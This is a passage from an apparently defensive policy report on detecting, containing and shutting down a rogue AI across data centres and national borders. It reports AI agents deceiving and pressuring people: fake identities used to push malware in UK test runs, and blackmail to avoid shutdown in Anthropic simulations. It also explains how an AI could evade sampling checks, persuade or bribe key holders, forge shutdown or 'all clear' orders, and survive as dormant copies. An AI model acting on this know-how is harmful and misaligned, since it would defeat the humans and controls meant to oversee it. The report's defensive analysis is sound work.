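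Power readings are more useful for machines that should be idle. If a server listed as idle or broken in the developer's records is drawing full power, staff have a reason to inspect it immediately, without first identifying the job. To avoid this check, an AI would have to share machines with approved work and compete with that work for time and memory.

### Network traffic and approved code

Traffic between chips helps identify large training jobs. When Rahman and Tajdari tried to hide training spread over several chips in one server, their detector still caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. They didn't test jobs that ran across several servers.

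An operator could also limit the speed of the links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* analyses this restriction. A low enough limit would make it impractical for separate groups of chips to train a large model together, and software changes could not get round the limit if it were built into the wiring. However, a group of chips large enough to serve customers would also be large enough to run a rogue AI.

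Traffic into and out of the data centre could show whether the operator is running undeclared jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that records the time and a fingerprint of all this traffic. If inspectors ask about a period, the operator has to show that its declared jobs account for the fingerprints. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the data it came from, so the operator has to hand over details only for the periods that inspectors choose. The operator can't substitute false data afterwards, because finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

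A job that sent nothing out of the cluster would leave no messages to match, but it also couldn't affect anything outside. If it later sent a message, it might try to hide it inside permitted output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with the similar problem of someone smuggling out a model's weights by making small changes to its replies.

A model usually has several possible next words, and a program picks one using random numbers. A separate server with the same numbers can calculate which word the program should have picked and flag replies that are too unlikely. In a test with one open model, this check cut the amount of data that could be smuggled out in replies to less than 0.5 per cent of the original, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. In the paper's example, stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead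 of about one.

Attestation can prevent an AI from replacing an approved program with its own, but many approved programs are very flexible. Software that serves a language model will usually accept different weights and almost any input, so attestation would have to cover both to be much use. In a developer's cluster, it should also identify the person or system that approved the job. Otherwise, an agent using an employee's account could start an approved program for its own purposes.

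Cloud customers would want to keep details of this kind secret. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could combine their private records into a signed summary showing, for example, that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation. This might satisfy a government enforcing a limit on training, but it would reveal much less about a rogue AI, which could easily stay under the limit.

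Petrie and Aarne note that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses attestation to produce credible records of how a model was trained. Software controls are generally the quickest to introduce, but they are easier to alter or replace than firmware. Barnett and colleagues gave software monitoring their lowest grade for technical readiness in 2025 and thought it might be easier to subvert than other methods.

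In principle, cryptography could prove that a chip had performed a particular calculation correctly. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), however, existing proofs can take minutes and a great deal of extra computing power for each query to a large language model. That is far too slow for a busy service. For now, inspectors would usually do better to check a job by running it again.

### Re-running a random sample

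Checking a job by re-running it takes four steps.

1. The cluster saves the job's program, weights, inputs, random numbers and results, and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of the whole record.
2. After the job has finished, the inspectors choose a random sample of jobs.
3. The operator hands over the records for those jobs, and the inspectors confirm that they match the fingerprints.
4. The inspectors run the jobs again on machines they trust and compare the results.

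A long training run can be checked by repeating short sections between saved copies of the weights. If the repeated work takes as much computing power as the original, checking 1 per cent of jobs adds about 1 per cent to the computing bill.

Re-running a job exposes it if it did something other than what its record describes, but might not if the record is accurate but misleading. For example, an AI could register its own planning as a test of a customer-service program, and repeating the job would give matching results. In a developer's cluster, staff or another AI can check for this by reading the inputs and outputs of the sampled jobs. A cloud provider would often need the customer's consent to do this.

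Suppose that inspectors check a fraction *s* of all jobs and that each check of a disguised job exposes it with probability *d*. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* disguised jobs is

1 − (1 − *sd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1 per cent of jobs are checked and each check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a disguised job, the chance of exposing at least one of 500 disguised jobs is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92 per cent.

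| Jobs checked | 50 disguised jobs | 500 disguised jobs | 5,000 disguised jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random checks therefore work well only against an AI that runs many jobs, and even then they take time. At a checking rate of 1 per cent, the chance of having caught the AI reaches 50 per cent after about 138 disguised jobs. If it ran 50 a day, this would take nearly three days, about as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

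False alarms are less of a problem for re-runs than for the classifiers. If a cluster runs a million jobs a day and the inspectors re-run 10,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about one false alarm a day. Such a low rate is hard to achieve, though, because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips or when the server is processing other requests at the same time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the trusted clusters needed for these checks among the things still to be built. It also calls for tests to detect programs and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

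Inspectors who re-run a sample of jobs can check only those on the operator's list, so a larger sample won't reveal an unlisted job. They also need a method that accounts for all the machines, such as traffic fingerprints or power readings.

### If the AI can predict or influence the sample

The figure of 92 per cent assumes that the AI can't tell which jobs the inspectors will check. If it can foresee nine checks in ten and behaves honestly during those, the effective checking rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of catching it drops to 22 per cent. If it can foresee every check and behaves honestly each time, the chance is zero.

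An AI could also influence the sample without predicting it. In each case below, inspectors check 1 per cent of whatever they are sampling, unless the AI has reduced that rate.

| What the AI does | Chance of catching it at least once |
| --- | --- |
| Runs 500 disguised jobs and can't affect the sample | 92% |
| Floods the cluster with harmless jobs, so that the inspectors can check only 0.1% | 22% |
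| Combines its work into five large jobs | 2.5% |
| Runs all its jobs on five machines when the inspectors sample whole machines | 5% |
| Uses one disguise that has an even chance of defeating every check | 50% |

Inspectors can prevent most of this by randomly choosing which jobs to check only after each job has finished and the cluster has submitted its fingerprint. They should use a source of random numbers that no machine in the cluster can read or change. The AI then has to decide how to behave before anyone knows which jobs will be checked. Operators also have to keep the full records until inspectors choose, which could take a lot of storage.

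The number of checks should rise with the amount of work, so that flooding the cluster with harmless jobs doesn't protect the disguised ones. Inspectors should also sample equal slices of chip time instead of whole jobs or machines. If the AI's five large jobs contain as much work as 500 ordinary ones, they make up 500 slices, and the chance of catching at least one returns to 92 per cent.

Better sampling doesn't help with the last row of the table. In the original calculation, each check independently has a 50 per cent chance of missing a disguised job. But if all the jobs use the same disguise and the check can't detect it, every repeat of the check will fail too. The chance of catching the AI stays at about 50 per cent, even if inspectors examine every job in the cluster.

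The inspectors would do better to add a second method that works differently. If the disguise has an even chance of defeating each method, and the two chances are independent, applying both methods to enough jobs raises the chance of catching the AI to about 75 per cent. Combining a re-run with an outside power measurement is likely to come closer to that figure than using two AI reviewers based on the same model.

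## Shutdown across national borders

Even with a complete list of the servers running a rogue AI, responders could switch off only those in countries that allowed it. Shutting down a server abroad requires a law that permits it, an official willing to use that law, and an operator who carries out the shutdown. An AI with copies in five countries keeps running until all five have shut them down.

The wait for a complete shutdown grows with the number of countries involved, even if all are equally diligent. Suppose each country takes two days on average, independently of the others, and is equally likely to act in any given hour until it does. The last of *n* countries then finishes after an average of 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) days, which is 4.6 days for five countries and 7.2 for twenty. If one country refuses, the shutdown is never completed. The remaining copies of the AI can also detect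 the first shutdowns and use the time to move. Responders could wait until every country was ready, but the AI would run at full strength in the meantime.

Gruetzemacher writes that if an AI is entrenched around the world, states can either coordinate with each other or violate another state's sovereignty. He leaves the geopolitics of that choice out of his framework.

### From an alarm in one country to a switch in another

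A developer in country A that discovers a copy of its model on a rented server in country B first has to report it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. If detection took six days, as it did at OpenAI, a developer could meet the European deadline and still leave the AI 11 days to act before the report was filed.

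Country A then needs evidence that this server is running the AI, and the hosting company in country B may hold the account records that would prove it. In most of the EU, a regulation that applies from 18 August 2026 lets authorities in one member state demand such records directly from a provider in another. The provider has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation does not give anyone the power to turn off a server.

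Elsewhere, A usually has to make a formal request for legal assistance, which goes from A's justice ministry to B's and then often to a court. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, have 24-hour contact points that can get evidence preserved much sooner. But B's law still determines whether anyone may shut the server down.

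That law normally requires a suspected crime. If the AI broke into the server, B can treat the case as hacking. If it rented the server and paid its bills, the only offence may be giving a false name on a form, and B's police might reasonably doubt that this justifies seizing a company's equipment.

Turning a server off is quick compared with the preparation for it. Microsoft reported that in its 2020 operation against TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers, it could sometimes find a new server, settle the legal method and have the server disabled in under three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. These companies already knew Microsoft and were cooperating with it, and Microsoft had obtained an American court order before the operation began.

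### What two botnet takedowns achieved

The operators of a botnet such as TrickBot control it through command servers spread across many countries. Taking down such a botnet is the closest that governments and companies come to practicing a cross-border shutdown against an opponent who reacts.

Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers they first targeted. The operators tried to add 59 replacements, and Microsoft's side disabled 58 of them. By 18 October 2020, 120 of the 128 servers (94 per cent) were down. But TrickBot survived, and in May 2021 the security firm Check Point ranked it as the most widespread malware it tracked.

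Governments prepared far longer to shut down Emotet, another botnet, which German police had been investigating since August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries (Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States) took over its servers together. The FBI had to alert authorities in more than 50 countries where Emotet was using hosting companies' machines. The police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a file, which removed the malware that April.

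Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, through computers that TrickBot still controlled. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines. That was about 8 per cent of the US Justice Department's earlier total of 1.6 million over roughly nine months, although the two counts cover periods of different lengths.

Seizing a few central servers might achieve much less against a rogue AI than it did against Emotet, because every complete copy of the AI can make its own decisions, whereas most machines in a botnet are useless without their command servers. On the other hand, large models need much scarcer hardware than Emotet did. The Emotet operation kept the botnet small for most of a year, which would be a worthwhile result against an AI, but preparing the operation took almost two and a half years.

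### The RAND exercise

RAND has tested how American officials might handle the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, and had to recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

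In the first round, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur in other countries. In the second round, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls and whose goals are unknown. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

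Participants in every run spent much of the first round on who was responsible, because their best responses excluded one another.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
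| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

An AI would gain time if its attack looked like the work of a rival state, because the countries whose help mattered most to a shutdown would be preparing to fight each other. A government mobilising against China, for example, could not easily ask it to shut down data centres.

Attribution was prominent partly because the exercise withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants to discuss it. The participants were also advising only the American government, so the exercise gives no evidence of how Chinese officials would have answered a request for help. But the responses would conflict in a real attack too.

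Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The United States could isolate data centres at home without waiting for attribution, but it would need other governments to isolate those abroad.

Participants asked for ways to shut down particular systems instead of everything at once, and doubted that the government could do either. Many of the machines belong to private companies, some of them foreign. Participants in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, in which case even a willing partner would need a trusted line to receive the request. Many participants thought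 an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second round.

### Power over a product and power over a machine

New AI laws mostly give governments power over a model as a product. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work well against a company selling a dangerous model, but a rogue copy on a stranger's server isn't for sale, and the provider, like the Commission, may have no access to it.

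The power to stop a running machine comes mainly from older law on crime and cybersecurity.

| Measure | Who or what it reaches | Use against a copy on somebody else's server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | Only if the provider can still control the copy |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger cloud and data-centre operators | Possible, since national authorities can give binding instructions to remedy an incident |
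| American warrants for remote access | Computers in the United States that are involved in a crime | Possible once investigators have found the server and a judge agrees |
| The proposed AI Kill Switch Act | Developers | Not yet law, and limited for the same reason as the AI Act |

In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used warrants to delete the malware PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, in an international operation led by French police. Each country still needed its own legal authority for the machines on its territory. Such a warrant might not work against a rogue AI, which might be harder to delete than PlugX and might react when agents tried.

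NIS2 may be the more useful model because it addresses the operator directly. However, it was written for ordinary cyber incidents, and an operator could argue that a customer's AI running normally on a paid account is not an incident. Legislators could resolve this by naming this kind of emergency in the law and stating who can order a halt, for how long, and who pays if the alarm was false. Without such a law, B's officials might agree that a server should be shut down but have no power to order it.

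### The American–Chinese incident channel

The back channel that RAND's participants wanted has since become official policy. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention switching anything off. They are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

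In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development on 12 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

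Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

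An incident channel could still help a great deal with attribution. If Washington warned China that an American company's agents had escaped, and did so before Chinese networks came under attack, China would have less reason to suspect an American operation. But the government receiving a warning would have to believe it. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. An official who holds Bessent's view could waste the first days of a crisis blaming the wrong country.

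### Why a state might not act

A government that receives a request has to decide whether the alarm is real, and whether acting alone would achieve anything. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the alarm, *r* the chance that every other country with a copy also acts, *H* the harm that a complete shutdown would spare it and *c* the cost of its own part. If a partial shutdown were worthless, the government would act only when

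*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If a shutdown cost $1 billion and the rogue AI would otherwise do $20 billion of harm, a government certain that the others would join in would act once it thought an alarm was 5 per cent likely to be real. If it thought there was only a 25 per cent chance that the others would act, that threshold would rise to 20 per cent. Governments that doubt each other therefore need stronger evidence before they act, and all of them may wait. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because shutting down most copies has value even if some survive.

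Suspicion of motives lowers *p*. A rival that wanted to slow down a country's AI industry might also ask it to turn off a large data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already have reason to sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that took this seriously would consider whether each alarm from abroad was an attempt at sabotage.

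A government might also want to keep the AI because it was earning money locally, or because its skill at hacking or research would be valuable to the state. Cooperative governments are also tempted, though less strongly. RAND's participants wanted to capture versions of the rogue AI for study, which would make sense in a secure laboratory but would mean deliberately keeping a copy.

### Agreeing on a simultaneous shutdown in advance

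Gruetzemacher suggests preparing for accidental loss of control by planning simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions and negotiating in advance how to cut connections across borders. Shutting systems down simultaneously would arguably be more valuable against a rogue AI, which can respond to the first shutdown by moving elsewhere. However, Gruetzemacher expects preparations against an adversary to be politically difficult because they need authorisation at the national security level.

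Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a broader global "Compute Pause Button" with rules, enforcement and verification. They cite the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents, but concede that the political will may not exist. They would identify dangerous training by the amount of computing power involved, and one threshold they mention is a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A rogue AI on a single eight-chip server would have less than one ten-thousandth of that computing power. The agreement might still provide the registries, inspectors and contacts that an emergency shutdown would need.

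A narrower agreement could require each country to isolate a named server, by cutting its outside connections for 24 hours, when it receives a request in an agreed format. The country would decide within that day whether to switch the server off. Its legislature would have passed the necessary law beforehand. Isolation would stop the copy from moving or acting on the outside world, and would cost much less than closing a data centre. It also would not commit any country to A's account of who was responsible. If isolation lowered the cost in the example from $1 billion to $50 million, a government that thought there was a 25 per cent chance of the others acting would need to be only 1 per cent sure.

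The same ease would make the arrangement open to abuse. As with stop commands, forged requests could disable computers that people needed for their defence, and requiring more signatures to prevent forgery would slow the response to a genuine emergency. Limiting how many servers one request can name would reduce the damage from a forgery, but would also slow the response. After a few false alarms had cut off paying customers for a day, operators would probably start asking for proof before complying.

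States would also insist on exempting military and intelligence data centres, where outsiders could not check whether a shutdown had happened. An AI that got into one would be safe from foreign shutdown requests, and the host state might be too embarrassed to admit it was there. Countries outside the agreement would pose the same problem without breaking any promise.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that each knows what would follow if a rival's project became too dangerous. If a country refused to act against a rogue AI, this could mean warning it that other states may disable the hardware themselves. The threat might persuade a reluctant government, but carrying it out could start the conflict that RAND's participants feared. The approach is also better suited to a conspicuous training site than to a rented server in a building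 full of other people's machines.

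## Bribery, pressure and deception of human operators

Even when the law allows a shutdown, a server in a foreign data centre keeps running until a technician unplugs it or a manager stops it remotely. Other people have to order the shutdown, sign commands and maintain the firmware that executes them. An AI that couldn't bypass the hardware controls could try to bribe, threaten, persuade or deceive these people.

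| Person | Help the AI might want | Delay the AI might want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre technician | Leave a server running and report it as off | Wait for a supervisor before touching it |
| Holder of a signing key | Sign a licence or a harmful update | Be out of reach when a stop command needs a signature |
| Firmware engineer | Approve code that weakens the off-switch | Ask for another week of tests on a repair |
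| Official who gives the order | Declare the emergency over | Ask for stronger evidence before acting |

A rogue AI can usually persuade people to delay a shutdown more easily than it can persuade them to help it. If a technician reports that a running server is off, an audit can prove the lie. But an official who asks for stronger evidence may be doing the job properly, and may never learn that an AI encouraged those doubts. An AI that needs three hours to copy itself elsewhere would have enough time if the official decided to wait until morning.

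A rogue AI can sometimes defeat a stop command just by delaying it. But if the AI depends on a licence that expires, it needs someone to sign a new one, which leaves evidence.

Gruetzemacher draws on a RAND proposal to secure systems so well that even a superintelligent AI would have to rely on methods that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people. If the proposal worked, an attempt to bribe a technician would be a sign that the technical defences were holding. The attempt would still be a serious threat unless the technician refused and reported it.

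### The British test runs of July 2026

The clearest known case of an AI pressuring a human gatekeeper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

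| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 first tried the methods the test intended and failed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that it then wrongly assumed a public software project belonged to the network it was attacking. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project, researched its maintainers, and used fake identities to press one of them to accept the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public examined the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this and used one of its fake identities to vouch for the code, but the maintainer refused again. The run ended when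 its time ran out. The timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report covers 34.5 hours.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, but they did find that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents had used the accounts it left behind.

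The agents were trying to complete their task, and nobody was trying to shut them down. AISI also misconfigured some runs, so the agent believed it had no permitted way to succeed, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off and the agents had open internet access.

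Two follow-up studies in October examined whether the model understood what it was doing. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from shortly before the attack in the transcript, it attacked in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When the researchers added a warning to the model's notes that it might harm real people, the attack rate fell to 13 per cent, according to Infobae. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

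Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A technician therefore shouldn't expect to stop such an agent partway through an attack by appealing to its conscience.

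Human review stopped the attack, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. The maintainer's decision was also fairly easy, since the code came from a stranger and somebody had publicly called it malware. A technician who receives a false order in her manager's name would face a harder decision. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

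### How persuasive AI systems are

Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer, but AI systems have done much better in controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by AISI, Oxford and other universities, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

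| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | How much more AI caused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

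The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters.

These participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, usually for about a quarter of an hour, with at most £1 at stake, whereas a key holder who signed a false licence could lose their career. The effect on opinions also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, but this offers little protection when the AI needs only one signature.

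The result for the slowed AI suggests defending against persuasion by giving the AI no opportunity to argue. If key holders accept only short requests in a fixed format and discuss them only with colleagues they know, the AI loses much of its advantage. Limiting its speed isn't enough, since the slowed version was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters after hours of practice.

### Blackmail in simulations

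In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would resort to threats. In the best-known scenario, a model reading a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs in one version. Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), covers simulations with 16 models from several companies. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

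Critics object that the scenario steered the model towards a threat by giving it a secret, a deadline and few other options. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so many important facts side by side might have made blackmail unusually obvious. In another version, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it was merely playing along, but work by Järviniemi and colleagues gives reason to distrust what models say about whether a situation is real. The 96 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would threaten an operator.

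The executive in the scenario was about to act, but Anthropic points out in its summary that a model might also act against people who pose a more distant threat. An AI that expected compute denial could therefore collect secrets about key holders long before anyone needed their signatures. Employers can weaken this pressure by promising that staff who report blackmail won't lose their jobs over the secret used against them.

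### What bribed insiders have cost

Human criminals have shown how valuable a corrupt employee can be. From 2012, Muhammad Fahd bribed staff at an AT&T call centre in Washington State to unlock phones from the company's network. When a new system made this harder in 2013, he paid them to install malware that let him unlock the phones himself. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme covered about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million, and one employee received $428,500 over five years. AT&T found the malware in 2013 after noticing a surge in unlock requests, but the scheme continued until 2017.

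An AI would have the same reason to get a bribed insider to install access that works without the insider. Responders who catch a corrupt technician should therefore assume that other changes to the machines remain.

In a second case, from 2020, a Russian man named Egor Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov that August, before any damage was done.

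A rogue AI may struggle to raise such sums, since the model in METR's earnings test made no money. But it could steal the money, and deceiving someone may cost nothing.

### Two-person rules and reports of bribes

A two-person rule requires two people to carry out a sensitive action together, so a briber needs two accomplices. The rule's strength depends heavily on whether people who refuse a bribe report it. Suppose that each person an AI approaches has a 5 per cent chance of accepting and a 30 per cent chance of reporting the offer, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. If the AI keeps trying until somebody reports it, its chance of recruiting one person before then is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14 per cent. Its chance of recruiting two is that figure squared, or about 2 per cent.

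| Share who accept | Share who report | Chance of recruiting one person first | Chance of recruiting two first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 30% | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 16% |

The AI can't improve these odds by persisting, because every further approach carries the same risk of a report. Money improves them, as the last row shows, and so would careful research into who is in debt or angry with the company. Rewards for reporting lower them, but should at least cover offers that turn out to be harmless, or staff will keep quiet about ambiguous ones. The calculation assumes that a report exposes the whole operation, but a security team might mistake the AI for an ordinary criminal and close the case.

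Patience matters more once an AI has recruited operators. Suppose 12 technicians work in randomly chosen pairs, one pair a day, and an AI has bribed two of them. The two will share a shift on average once every 66 days, so an AI that wants them to install something together can wait about two months for that shift. It can't choose the day of an emergency shutdown, so there is only a 1.5 per cent chance that both are on duty when the order arrives. But there is a 32 per cent chance that at least one is on duty, and if a shutdown needs both people on the shift, one bribed technician is enough to delay it.

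As with quorum signing, stopping a machine should therefore take fewer people than starting it. Switching it on or changing it should need both technicians, but either could cut it off alone. To limit needless outages, managers could let a technician acting alone isolate only named AI servers, and only for a few hours.

A second person adds little protection against deception if both rely on the same false information. If an AI controls the screen that shows which servers are off, two honest technicians will confirm the same mistake. One of them should check the power draw or look at the machine. Separation of duties goes further by giving the decision, the signature and the physical work to different teams, preferably with different sources of information. This slows the response, because each team has to hear about the emergency and understand it.

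Replacing the second person with an AI reviewer would avoid bribery but not persuasion. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the AI tools his team used to analyse the Hugging Face attack were "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

### Forged orders and false "all clear" messages

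An AI could imitate an official instead of corrupting one, because a familiar face or voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which AI-generated versions of his colleagues gave the instructions.

If shutdown orders are signed, staff can check the signature instead of judging whether the sender seems genuine. Signatures also help when false orders far outnumber real ones. If a data centre receives one genuine shutdown order in ten years and an AI sends a false one every month, staff will see about 120 false orders for each real one. Without signatures, they would soon learn to ignore all such orders. But a signature shows only that somebody used the right key, and the key holder might have signed under threat. A signing device could therefore offer a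 second PIN that appears to work normally but silently warns colleagues.

In a call-back, the person who receives an order confirms it with the sender through a different channel, using contact details recorded in advance. A phone number in the message is useless, since the forger would answer it. An AI might spend months getting into a company's email, chat and telephone systems, which often depend on the same accounts. At least one channel should therefore be separate from all of them, such as a radio link or a colleague who can go to the building.

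Call-backs give an AI another way to cause delay, because it may only have to stop the phone from ringing. Staff need to know beforehand what to do if nobody answers. If a shutdown order has a valid signature, they could wait ten minutes and then isolate the server anyway. If they are calling to confirm an "all clear", they should leave the server off.

A forged "all clear" is usually more dangerous than a forged shutdown order, since it could restart the AI while responders believed it was still contained. An all clear should require more signatures than a shutdown, and a waiting period would give anyone whose signature was forged time to object.

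A forged shutdown order could make officials distrust the next genuine one. It could also disable people's own defences, so defensive systems need a stricter shutdown rule than ordinary AI servers, perhaps with two call-backs before anybody turns them off. However, the extra checks would also protect an AI that got into one of these systems.

Rehearsals show how long these steps take and whether anyone skips them under pressure. They should include someone playing an angry minister without a valid signature, and managers should praise the technician who refuses the order. But staff can mistake a drill for a real event. In January 2018, a Hawaii emergency worker sent a false missile warning to the whole state, and later said he had believed a drill was real. The recording used in the drill included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction,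 and afterwards required two people to send an alert. An AI could exploit the opposite mistake by telling staff that a genuine shutdown order is part of an exercise, so drill messages need signatures too.

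## Dormant copies and the restart after a shutdown

Even a genuine "all clear" can come too early. Cutting the power stops the chips but doesn't erase the weights stored on disk. An undiscovered copy can survive a long shutdown and run again when the machines are turned back on.

### Containment and neutralisation

Containment can leave the AI on idle disks, or even running inside a network it can't leave, so neutralisation still has to remove it. Gruetzemacher argues that if responders lift containment first, they would be roughly back where they were before the shutdown, because the AI can use the hardware again. They could even be worse off, since the AI may have learned from its failed attempt and the public may not accept a second shutdown.

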